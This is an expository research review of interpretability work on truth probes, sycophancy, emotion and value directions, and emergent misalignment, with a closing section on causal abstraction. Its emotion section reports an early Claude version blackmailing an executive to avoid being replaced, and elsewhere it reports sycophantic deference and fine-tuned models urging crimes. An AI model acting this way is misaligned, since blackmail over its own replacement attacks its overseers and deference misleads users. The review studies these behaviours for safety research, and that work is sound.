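This is a clear case of a shared mechanism. The models represent the colour the same way whether it is believed or real, but they also represent and use the difference between belief and reality. In one Qwen model, the belief directions also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so they don't just detect the word "believes". But the sentences were short and formulaic, and the prompt stated what was real, whereas in KaBLE a model has to rely on its own knowledge of what is true.

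### What does a truth direction follow?

Researchers have tried to read a model's knowledge from a "truth direction", along which its hidden states for true and false statements differ. They often find one for simple facts, such as the locations of cities. But the true statements in these tests are usually also widely believed, likely to appear in text, and what the model itself would say, so the direction could reflect any of these properties.

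Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated truth from the opinion of an era. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and compared falsehoods that these people would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether, with falsehoods on similar topics that they would have rejected. The direction that distinguished the two groups was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). Playing a character changed what the model said but had little effect on its representation of truth. The experiment is weaker evidence about opinions that are popular today.

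von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set truth against other properties. In one test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may not say so. In another, it has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]". The researchers also tested cases where the false answer was the likelier one.

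Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and nearly all rated the wrong answer in the correct brackets as more truthful. The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts plus questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, this probe ranked true answers above false ones perfectly in all three tests. The model therefore represents truth separately from both Nora's belief and obedience to instructions, although most earlier probes had mixed truth with obedience. Other confusions may remain, since in Gemma 4 one of the earlier probes did almost perfectly on these tests but failed badly when true answers appeared in conversations with characters who would deny them.

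Truth is harder to separate from what the model accepts. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a truth probe's reading changed with the answer the model kept after the user's next message. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that when researchers trained models on false claims, truth probes placed those claims closer to true statements. We should expect this, because a model can only represent as true what it takes to be true. A truth direction is therefore a poor guide to the facts when the model is mistaken.

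A model can still give an answer that agrees with the user but differs from what the model accepts as true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including ethical judgments and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but they did little better than chance when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the cases together did well, so the failures don't show that the model lacks a general truth direction.

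Steering experiments suggest that accuracy and deference are separate. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 3 towards truthfulness improved its factual accuracy but didn't make it less likely to give in to users. Steering it against deference made it give in much less often and changed its accuracy little. But Ying and colleagues found that steering along their most general truth direction made answers slightly worse, while more specific directions improved them. The model may represent truth in general without using that representation to choose its answers.

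### Saying something and believing it

People also find it hard to separate what is true from what they believe. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. By asserting that it is raining, the speaker implies that she believes it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether sentences like Moore's "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" made sense when a speaker called Robin said them. A model that treated "it is raining" and "Robin believes it is raining" as the same claim would treat Moore's sentence as equivalent to "It is raining, but it isn't." Except for Claude Haiku 5.5 when it reasoned before answering, the models accepted Moore's sentence more often than a contradiction and less often than an ordinary sentence, as people do.

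The models' answers also depended on whether Robin was asserting anything. When she read the first half from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose much less.

The models may have learned this from discussions of the paradox. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Their judgments about Robin were also inconsistent. When her evidence supported a claim she disbelieved, the models expected her to deny it. Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked who might say Moore's sentence, the models included a speaker in the same position. They separate what Robin believes from what her evidence supports, but seem to judge her sentence by a remembered rule instead of working out what she would say.

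## Do models merge different kinds of good and bad?

People distinguish many kinds of good and bad. They can call a surgeon skilful but cruel, for example. But their judgments of one kind predict their judgments of others. In the 1950s, the psychologists Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Three dimensions captured most of the pattern in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later surveys found roughly the same three dimensions in many countries.

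These dimensions summarise people's ratings. People tend to rate soft things as kind, but they can still tell softness from kindness. A language model with the same pattern would resemble people, so the pattern alone wouldn't show that the model merges different kinds of good.

### Twenty-eight scales in a model's vocabulary

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's pattern in the vectors that models assign to words before any layer has processed them. They compared these vectors with a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, using 301 words and 28 scales. To find the direction for a scale, they averaged the differences between the vectors of ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful". A word's score on the scale was the cosine between its vector and this direction.

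In three Gemma 3 models, these scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Scales that were correlated in the survey also tended to be correlated in the models. Three dimensions captured 40 to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales; they would have captured about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first dimension was clearly evaluation, and the third was close to activity. The second was closer to what Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", which runs from "plain" to "spicy", than to potency. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

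Kozlowski and colleagues then moved a word along one scale and asked the model about another. For example, they made "winter" more beautiful and asked whether the model associated it more with "kind" or "cruel". The model became more likely to choose "kind". If $w$ is the word's vector, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the directions of two scales, each of length one, then moving the word a distance $c$ along the first scale changes its position on the second by

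$$(w + c\,d_1)\cdot d_2 - w\cdot d_2 = c\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the directions. With a cosine of 0.3, the word moves 30% as far along the second scale as along the first.

Later layers could have corrected for this geometric alignment, but the models' answers also changed roughly in proportion to the cosine. For the most closely aligned scales, the average change was about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and less in the larger ones.

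Two separate but associated concepts fit the result better than one merged concept does. Around half of the variation lies outside the three main dimensions, so the models have plenty of information to tell the scales apart. The question also invited the model to associate freely, and a person who came to find winter more beautiful might well call it kinder too. A stricter test would be to describe a beautiful but cruel queen and ask the model whether she is kind.

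Removing the overlap between scales may make a model's concepts less like people's. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that made the directions more independent, the correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings fell by about 20%. An engineer might use such a transformation to steer one property without affecting others, but it would remove some of the associations that people have with the words.

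### How Claude represents 171 emotions

Emotions are a harder test, because fear, grief and rage are all unpleasant but lead people to do different things. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it and averaged the hidden states. They then subtracted the average for all emotions and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies.

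Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had similar directions, while joy and sadness had roughly opposite directions. The largest dimension accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from panic to joy. The second accounted for 15% and separated calm, reflective emotions from intense ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first dimension correlated with ratings of pleasantness (0.81) and the second with ratings of arousal (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the vectors for the emotion words alone might show a similar pattern.

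Steering shows whether the model uses differences between equally unpleasant emotions. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from a company's email that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The final version recognised the test too often for its results to be useful. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, while steering towards "calm" reduced it to 0%.

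A single concept of feeling bad could not produce all of the steering results, because unpleasant emotions did not always make the model behave worse. Steering towards "sad" reduced blackmail, as did steering towards "happy". Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts. Steering towards anger increased blackmail at low strengths, but at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

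In other tests, pleasantness mattered more. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to go along with users' implausible claims, such as a claim that their paintings predict the future. Similarly, when Sofroniew and colleagues steered with "blissful" while the model read about an activity, it became more likely to choose that activity, and steering with "hostile" made it less likely to. A researcher who looked only at these tests could easily conclude that the model has one scale of pleasantness and no separate emotions.

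### Whose emotion is it?

The emotion directions don't distinguish the assistant from other speakers, though a phrase such as "Claude is afraid" implies that they do. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write conversations in which the user and the assistant felt different emotions. The direction for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns was very similar to the direction for the user's emotion during the user's turns. The directions were also similar when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

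Activity along an emotion's direction can also rise when nobody in the text feels that emotion. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, activity along the "terrified" direction rose even while the model was still reading the user's cheerful message. The direction seems to respond to frightening situations as well as to frightened people.

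The model uses the same direction for different people's emotions, but as a whole it still keeps track of who feels what. At any point in a conversation, the directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular. When a text about two people with different emotions referred back to one of them, the direction for that person's emotion became active again, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed mostly inactive.

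Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a record of a character's emotion that would stay active even when the character was talking about something else. A probe trained on several kinds of conversation identified the right emotion from 15 options 39 to 83% of the time. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations. The model may instead work out a character's emotion from earlier text when it is relevant.

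### Predicting the side effects of steering

In Claude, sadness and desperation had opposite effects on blackmail, but in a smaller model, steering towards one unpleasant emotion can strengthen another. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and had it rate them for six emotions, from 0 to 10, after each sentence. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness.

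Bigelow and colleagues used the model's ratings to place the six emotions on a two-dimensional map. The distances between emotions on this map correlated at 0.93 with distances based on human ratings of pleasantness and arousal. The map distances also helped predict the side effects of steering, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for six story genres. An engineer could therefore use such a map to anticipate which other emotions will change when steering targets one of them.

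This result doesn't show that the model confuses sadness with anger, because the questions were about the whole story, and a sad story often has angry people in it. To test for confusion, the researchers could use a story about a grieving widow and her furious son, steer the model towards sadness, and ask how each character feels. If the model had merged the two emotions, it would describe both characters as sadder and angrier.

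Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) found in *SteeringSafety* that such side effects vary across models and steering methods. If one general dimension of good and bad caused them, they should be similar. The researchers used five methods to make three small models refuse less, make fewer false claims or show less bias, and measured the effects on other behaviour with 18 datasets. Steering against refusal made Llama 3.1 8B much worse at rejecting toxic statements and at answering simple moral questions, but it hardly changed these abilities in Qwen 2.5 7B.

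Other side effects changed direction depending on the model or the steering method. When Siu and colleagues steered models away from contradicting a text they had been given, Gemma 2 2B agreed more with left-leaning political opinions and Llama agreed more with right-leaning ones. In another test, two methods both made Llama less likely to invent facts, but one also made it less likely to contradict a given text, while the other made it more likely to.

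So a side effect seen with one method in one model may come from the method rather than from the model's concepts. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition could explain the side effects, but they didn't test this hypothesis.

### From insecure code to praising dictators

Another way to look for a general concept of badness is to train a model on one kind of bad behaviour and see what else changes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

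*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

One explanation is that the model has a merged concept of badness. If insecure code, cruelty and crime all depend on one internal quantity, training that increases one will increase the others.

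A second explanation is that the model infers the author's character from the fine-tuning examples. Someone who quietly gives a customer insecure code is probably malicious in other ways too. Suppose a model initially treats a careful author as a million times more likely than a malicious one, and that a careful author would write insecure code in 1% of cases and a malicious one in 50%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after four examples a malicious author is about six times more likely than a careful one. But if a teacher has asked for insecure code, a careful author would provide it too, so the examples aren't evidence of malice. Fine-tuning doesn't calculate these odds explicitly, but it could have a similar effect.

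The third explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Let $g$ be a general tendency to behave badly and $s$ a tendency to write bad code. Suppose the amount of bad code is $3g + s$ and the amount of bad behaviour elsewhere is $3g$. Training starts with both $g$ and $s$ at zero and continues until the amount of bad code reaches 1. Because $g$ has three times as much influence on the code as $s$, gradient descent changes $g$ three times as fast and stops at $g = 0.3$ and $s = 0.1$. The amount of bad behaviour elsewhere is now 0.9, although the training data contained none of it. The model could have learned the task with $s$ alone, but that would have taken a larger change.

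In this example, the model has two separate tendencies throughout and still becomes bad in general. Emergent misalignment by itself therefore isn't evidence of a merged concept. The table shows what each explanation predicts in three further experiments.

| Explanation | Training on different kinds of bad answer | Same insecure code, harmless purpose | Later training on good answers about another subject |
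|---|---|---|---|
| Merged concept | The same mixture of bad behaviour each time | Some bad behaviour, because the code is still insecure | Bad code and other bad behaviour decline together |
| Inferred character | Behaviour that fits whoever would give such answers | Little or none | Bad code may remain if it fits the new character |
| Easier general change | Broad bad behaviour whenever a general change helps most | Depends on whether a general change still helps | The general tendency declines, and some bad code may remain |

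### Different bad lessons

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested the first of these predictions in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in nine areas, including health, law, car maintenance and code. Every set of incorrect answers produced broad misbehaviour, and no set of correct answers did. For instance, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars told them to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

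But the form of misbehaviour varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong answers, such as telling people never to see a doctor, led to more absurd or satirical replies than training on subtly wrong ones. A single concept of badness would not by itself explain these differences.

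Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the models. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after training on incorrect answers, and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. The feature that most strongly produced misbehaviour was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Most of the other features in the top ten related to sarcasm, satire or fiction.

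These features also had different effects. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods. Steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase falsehoods. GPT-4o therefore has at least two separable kinds of badness. The autoencoder could have split one concept into several features, but that wouldn't easily explain why they have different effects.

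Wang and colleagues also ran a version of the third experiment in the table. They took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After only 35 steps, its rate of misaligned answers was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. Insecure code and other bad behaviour therefore did not fully change together, which is hard to explain if both depend on one quantity.

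Several of Wang and colleagues' results fit the idea that the model infers a character. When they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" or another persona unlike ChatGPT. This training only scores the model's own answers, so the model can't simply copy the style of a malicious author. They infer that general misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. That would also fit the third explanation.

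An experiment that separated two kinds of badness would be more decisive. Researchers could train one model to give kind but false answers and another to give cruel but true ones. If the models had a merged concept of badness, both should become cruel and dishonest. If they instead inferred a character, the first should become a flatterer and the second a harsh but honest critic.

### A character that existed before training

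If fine-tuning changes which character the model expresses, the model should already represent that character. Nadaf looked for this representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference between the hidden states had to come from the description.

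Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions for each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code). The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. They mostly did not overlap with the directions for writing style, which Nadaf found in the same way.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, and it gave broadly misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the hidden states throughout training, the rate was 0%. Removing the same number of random directions instead gave a rate of 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These directions can therefore cause broad misbehaviour, and the model had them before the harmful training began.

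It is less clear that the directions represent a character. A reckless speaker is worse than a careful one and also has a different personality, so a merged concept of badness could produce the same directions. Removing them during training also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf acknowledges that this may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character, or any character, rather than something specific to misalignment. To separate character from badness, researchers could compare characters who are bad in different ways, such as a reckless but honest pilot and a careful swindler.

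### Does the purpose of the code matter?

Nadaf also repeated Betley and colleagues' comparison between insecure code and the same code written for teaching. Nadaf measured how much a single training step raised the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, relative to aligned ones. Training on ordinary insecure code raised it more than training on the teaching material in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The difference was small, about 7% of the effect shared by the two kinds of training.

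A first training step on harmless conversation pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code (cosines of 0.023 and 0.019). So the distance the first step moves the model towards bad answers isn't simply proportional to how bad the data is. Purpose makes a difference between datasets that contain the same code, but other properties of the text matter more when the content differs.

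After 375 steps, the model's answers no longer reflected the difference in purpose. Between 1.8 and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on ordinary insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0% after training on the teaching version. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment with the ordinary insecure code. Their comparison offers the most direct support for the idea that GPT-4o inferred a character, but this smaller model's behaviour did not reproduce their result, perhaps because its emergent misalignment was weak.

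If models infer a character from their training data, bad data should also have a larger effect when it is spread over several subjects. Someone who gives bad advice about both medicine and money is more likely to be generally malicious than someone who gives the same total amount about medicine alone. Nadaf tested this with a fixed amount of bad data. Spreading it over four subjects increased the probability of misaligned answers by more than the sum of the effects in four separately trained models. But this result reversed when the measure also included the probability of aligned answers. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.9% with four subjects and 15.4% on average with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

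### A villain who cares about fairness

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, doubt that a change of character is the whole explanation and suggest that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. To test this, they had four models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character answered 30 questions about moral values ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

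After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. But training on secure code also raised the share, to 48%, so much of the change came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. The answers also became less consistent when the same character answered the same question again. A measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after secure code. The models largely kept their general knowledge and their ability to follow simple instructions, so they hadn't just become less capable.

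When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. Without role-play, most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly all moral values, including care and fairness. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply selects one of these toxic characters, although a deceptive villain might also claim to care about fairness.

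Costa and Vicente looked inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B, by recording its hidden states for 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions these hidden states effectively varied along, using the participation ratio

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. If one has three times the variance of the other, the ratio is $4^2/(3^2+1^2) = 1.6$. Moving every character towards villainy by the same amount would leave the ratio unchanged. After training on insecure code, the ratio in the final layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model, and it fell by about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only about half a percentage point.

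Costa and Vicente propose that the model's concepts of "assistant", "helpful" and harmful behaviour merge during fine-tuning. If so, emergent misalignment would produce the merger rather than result from it. But the lower ratio doesn't show that these concepts merge, because a model could represent characters along fewer directions and still separate helpful from harmful. One could test whether the fine-tuned model can still tell a helpful answer from a harmful one and use the difference.

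They also cite Mingxuan Li and colleagues (2026) as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a general evil persona. Li and colleagues found that a question's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts whether the fine-tuned model will give a harmful answer. When they instead told a model to play an evil persona, the relationship between distance and harmful behaviour was different. If fine-tuning simply switched on that persona, the relationship should have been the same in both cases.

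These experiments have tested the third explanation, that a general change is easier to learn, less directly. Anna Soligo and colleagues propose it in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), and Nadaf suggests that the shared directions may be why a general change is easy. On that view, the second and third explanations are compatible, since changing a character the model already represents may be the smallest change that fits the data. Researchers could test the third explanation by training a model to write insecure code while keeping its other answers unchanged, then comparing how quickly it learns and how much its weights change with the same measurements for an unrestricted model. If the restricted model learned just as quickly and its weights changed no more, the general change would not be easier to learn, and something else would have to explain why the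 unrestricted model became bad in general.

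## What does merging do to an explanation in human terms?

Suppose a model condemns a saboteur whose colleague fell and broke a wrist, and an engineer explains that the model condemned the act because it judged the intention malicious. The explanation is easy to accept because the saboteur did mean harm, but it also implies things about what happened inside the model and how the model would have responded to a different story. If the model has merged intention and outcome, some of those implications are false.

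Explanations in human terms are easy to check in an invented model. For each story, the model computes a single number, $m = I + O$, where $I$ is 1 if someone meant harm and $O$ is 1 if harm occurred. It assigns $40m$ points of blame and condemns anyone who gets at least 40. A successful attack therefore gets 80, a failed attempt or an accident gets 40, and a story with neither intent nor harm gets 0. The model uses $I$ and $O$ only to compute $m$.

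### Which claims survive

If the model judged the intention malicious, some state inside it must represent the intention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for this: the state must carry information about the intention, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the intention.

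The number $m$ meets the first two conditions. Suppose malice and harm each occur in half of all stories and agree (both present or both absent) in 95% of them. Of every 21 acts the model condemns, 19 are then successful attacks, one is a failed attempt and one is an accident, so 20 were done with malice. Whether $m$ can misrepresent an intention depends on what $m$ represents. When $m$ is 1 for the careful roofer, it may misrepresent her intention or correctly represent something else.

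The explanation also leads us to expect certain verdicts if the story of the successful attack changes.

| Change to the story | What we would expect | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| No malice, and nobody gets hurt | No condemnation | No condemnation (0) |
| No malice, but the colleague still breaks a wrist | No condemnation | Condemnation (40) |
| Malice, but the colleague climbs down unhurt | As much blame as before | Half as much blame (40) |

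The first expectation holds because malice and harm disappear together. This is the change people most naturally imagine, because a roofer who means no harm leaves the rung alone and nobody falls. If we remove the malice but leave the harm as it was, the verdict changes only for the failed attempt. So the explanation is right about the person's intention in 20 of the 21 condemned acts, but the verdict depends on that intention alone in just one.

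### Two ways to raise the same number

The engineer might defend the explanation with a steering experiment, in which adding the "malice" direction makes the model assign more blame. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, describes a problem that affects such experiments. In its example, which uses invented risks, researchers believe that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. They don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, with HDL, which prevents it.

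| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

The instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" has no definite effect, because one way of following it gives a risk of 10% and another gives 80%. With the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume, the risk in the whole population is 48%, so following the instruction could lower or raise the risk. They call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would produce a single figure that depended on the diet or drug the researchers happened to use, and the data would not show that dependence.

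In a second version of the example, the risk depends only on the total (10% for low, 30% for medium and 80% for high). Setting the total to medium gives a risk of 30% however the researchers do it. But the effect on a different disease, which depends on HDL alone, is still ambiguous. The same manipulation can therefore have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another.

Steering is ambiguous when the engineer's direction is the sum of two directions that the model keeps separate, such as malice and harm. One unit of either raises the engineer's reading by the same amount. If malice mostly affects whether the model recommends dismissal, and harm mostly affects whether it recommends inspecting the ladders, the same rise in the reading can come with quite different advice. Steering along the sum adds both equally, so we can't tell from the result what either would do alone.

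If the model itself has merged intention and injury into $m$, raising $m$ by one has a definite effect, because the rest of the model responds only to $m$. But the engineer could describe this intervention equally well as "we made the model think the intention was worse" or "we made the model think the injury was worse", so the experiment is not evidence for the first description over the second.

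The engineer can test for this difference by raising the reading by the same amount in two ways, adding malice to a story or adding an injury, and comparing the effects on many different answers. Equal effects on blame alone would be weak evidence of merging, because a model with two separate concepts might happen to give them equal weight when assigning blame. Spirtes and Scheines point out that researchers who infer causes from data usually assume that such exact coincidences don't occur. If malice and injury had equal effects on each of a dozen unrelated answers, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

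### A cause that is too specific

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. *Proportionality* (2021) compares two explanations, that the red colour caused her to peck and that the scarlet colour did. The second is too specific, because it suggests that she would not have pecked at another shade of red. Yablo's principle is that causes should be "proportional to their effects" (Yablo, *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, 2001).

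Explaining the verdict on the successful attack by malice is like saying that Sophie pecked at a target because it was scarlet, when she would have pecked at any red one. The invented model would have condemned the attack without malice, so the cause that fits its verdict is the broader one, that someone meant harm or someone got hurt. The accident involved no malice, so there the explanation is false, just as it would be false to say that Sophie pecked at a crimson target because it was scarlet.

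Proportionality arguments usually favour psychological terms. Hitchcock notes in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* that Yablo used proportionality to defend mental causes against physical ones. A person's wish for a drink explains her walk to the kitchen better than the exact state of her neurons does, because she would also have gone in many slightly different neural states. With a merged concept, however, the human term is too narrow.

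Yablo thought that the claim about scarlet was false. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, instead holds that true causal claims can be more or less proportional. This seems right for the amount of blame, since malice did raise it from 40 to 80. In a later definition quoted by Hitchcock, Woodward prefers variables that let us state what depends on what without saying anything false or leaving anything out. The engineer could therefore keep the word "malice" and supply what was missing by saying that the model adds 40 points for malice and 40 for harm. This predicts the blame correctly in all four kinds of story.

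The total of malice and harm would predict the model's blame just as well as the two separately. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that proportionality counts against a description that discards information about the effect. The total discards none in the model's case, though it would discard a good deal for people. Cushman found that the outcome matters much more to people's judgments of blame than to their judgments of wrongness, so no single total could predict both.

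Proportionality also leaves open how broad a cause should be. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that criteria of this kind can favour explanations so general that they are nearly empty. For example, "The model condemned the act because its level of condemnation was high" fits the verdict perfectly but is useless as an explanation. An explanation of the merged model has to include what raises $m$, which means citing malice and harm as features of the story, though not as separate judgments in the model.

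### Intervening and translating

The engineer now has two explanations that predict the same verdicts. Either the model makes two judgments and adds them, or it has only one quantity. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory of causal abstraction as a foundation for interpretability. Under this theory, the engineer can compare the explanations by changing the model's internal states and checking whether each explanation still predicts the results.

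Let $L$ be the model's own computation and $H$ the description in human terms. Let $i$ be a change inside the model, and $\omega(i)$ the same change in human terms. The function $\tau$ translates the model's state into human terms. The description is faithful if, for every permitted change,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

The left side is the result of changing the model, running it and translating the output. The right side is what the description predicts from the translated change. If the two sides differ, the description is wrong about how the model works, even if it predicts every ordinary verdict.

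Suppose the engineer says that the model judges whether the intention was malicious ($A = 1$) or not ($A = 0$), registers the harm separately, and assigns $40A + 40O$ points of blame. The engineer identifies $A$ with $m$, because the label "intent to harm" referred to $m$. To test this, the engineer patches $m$ from one story into another. If the explanation is right, the patch should replace the judgment about intention but not the harm.

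| Story | Value of $m$ comes from | Blame the description predicts | Blame the model assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Failed attempt | 80 | 40 |
| Attack | Ordinary day | 40 | 0 |
| Failed attempt | Attack | 40 | 80 |
| Accident | Attack | 80 | 80 |

In the first row, the patch should make the careful roofer look malicious as well as harmful, and so double her blame. But $m$ has the same value in the failed attempt and the accident, so the patch changes nothing. The prediction is right in only eight of the 16 pairings of the four stories, those in which both stories have the same outcome.

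No other translation of $m$ would help, because it would have to turn $m = 1$ into "malicious" for the failed attempt and "not malicious" for the accident, and a function can't give two outputs for one input. Geiger and colleagues note that abstraction fails for any proposed match in which two texts lead to the same internal state but need different readings in human terms. A faithful description can therefore ignore distinctions that the model makes, but it can't add others. A description with one variable, the combined amount of malice and harm, passes all 16 tests.

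Unlike $m$, real hidden states usually retain traces of much of the text. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. With a powerful enough translation, an engineer might therefore find separate judgments of intention and harm in a model that never uses the two separately. Most researchers allow only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction, there is no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

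Geiger and colleagues (2025) accept that even a contorted translation can show that a network implements an algorithm, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. They expect a good explanation to predict what the system will do in new cases, which they think is more likely if the translation stays close to how the system works. This is another reason to test the translation on new stories.

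### What is a merged concept about?

Whether the merged model is wrong about the careful roofer when it condemns her depends on what its concept is about. Philosophers have studied the same question in people who mistake two things for one.

Camp (2002) discusses Fred, who has two big ants in his ant colony but thinks there is only one, which he calls Charley. Camp holds that Fred's thoughts about Charley are neither true nor false, but that his reasoning can still be valid. In *The Logic of Confusion*, MacFarlane explains how Camp would assess such thoughts. Two imaginary experts, who each take "Charley" to mean a different ant, judge what Fred says. If both say yes, the claim gets a "yes", and if they disagree, it gets a "yes and no". An argument is valid only if it preserves the good advice Fred could get from these experts.

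Sam could take the merged concept to mean malice, and Sal could take it to mean harm. They would agree about a successful attack but disagree about the careful roofer, so on Camp's view the model's judgment of her is not false. The model also hasn't reasoned badly when it infers that she should lose her job, because it uses the same concept throughout. Asking it to check its logic would therefore not uncover the problem.

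MacFarlane finds a flaw in Camp's rules. If the model applies its concept to both the careful roofer and the saboteur whose plan failed, Sam would reject this joint claim because only the saboteur meant harm, and Sal would reject it because only the careful roofer caused any. Camp's rules still give the claim a "yes and no", because they combine the values of its two halves. MacFarlane suggests that we instead call a claim true or false from each expert's perspective. The joint claim is then false from both perspectives, so the model is wrong about the pair on either reading, even though its judgment of each roofer is right on one reading.

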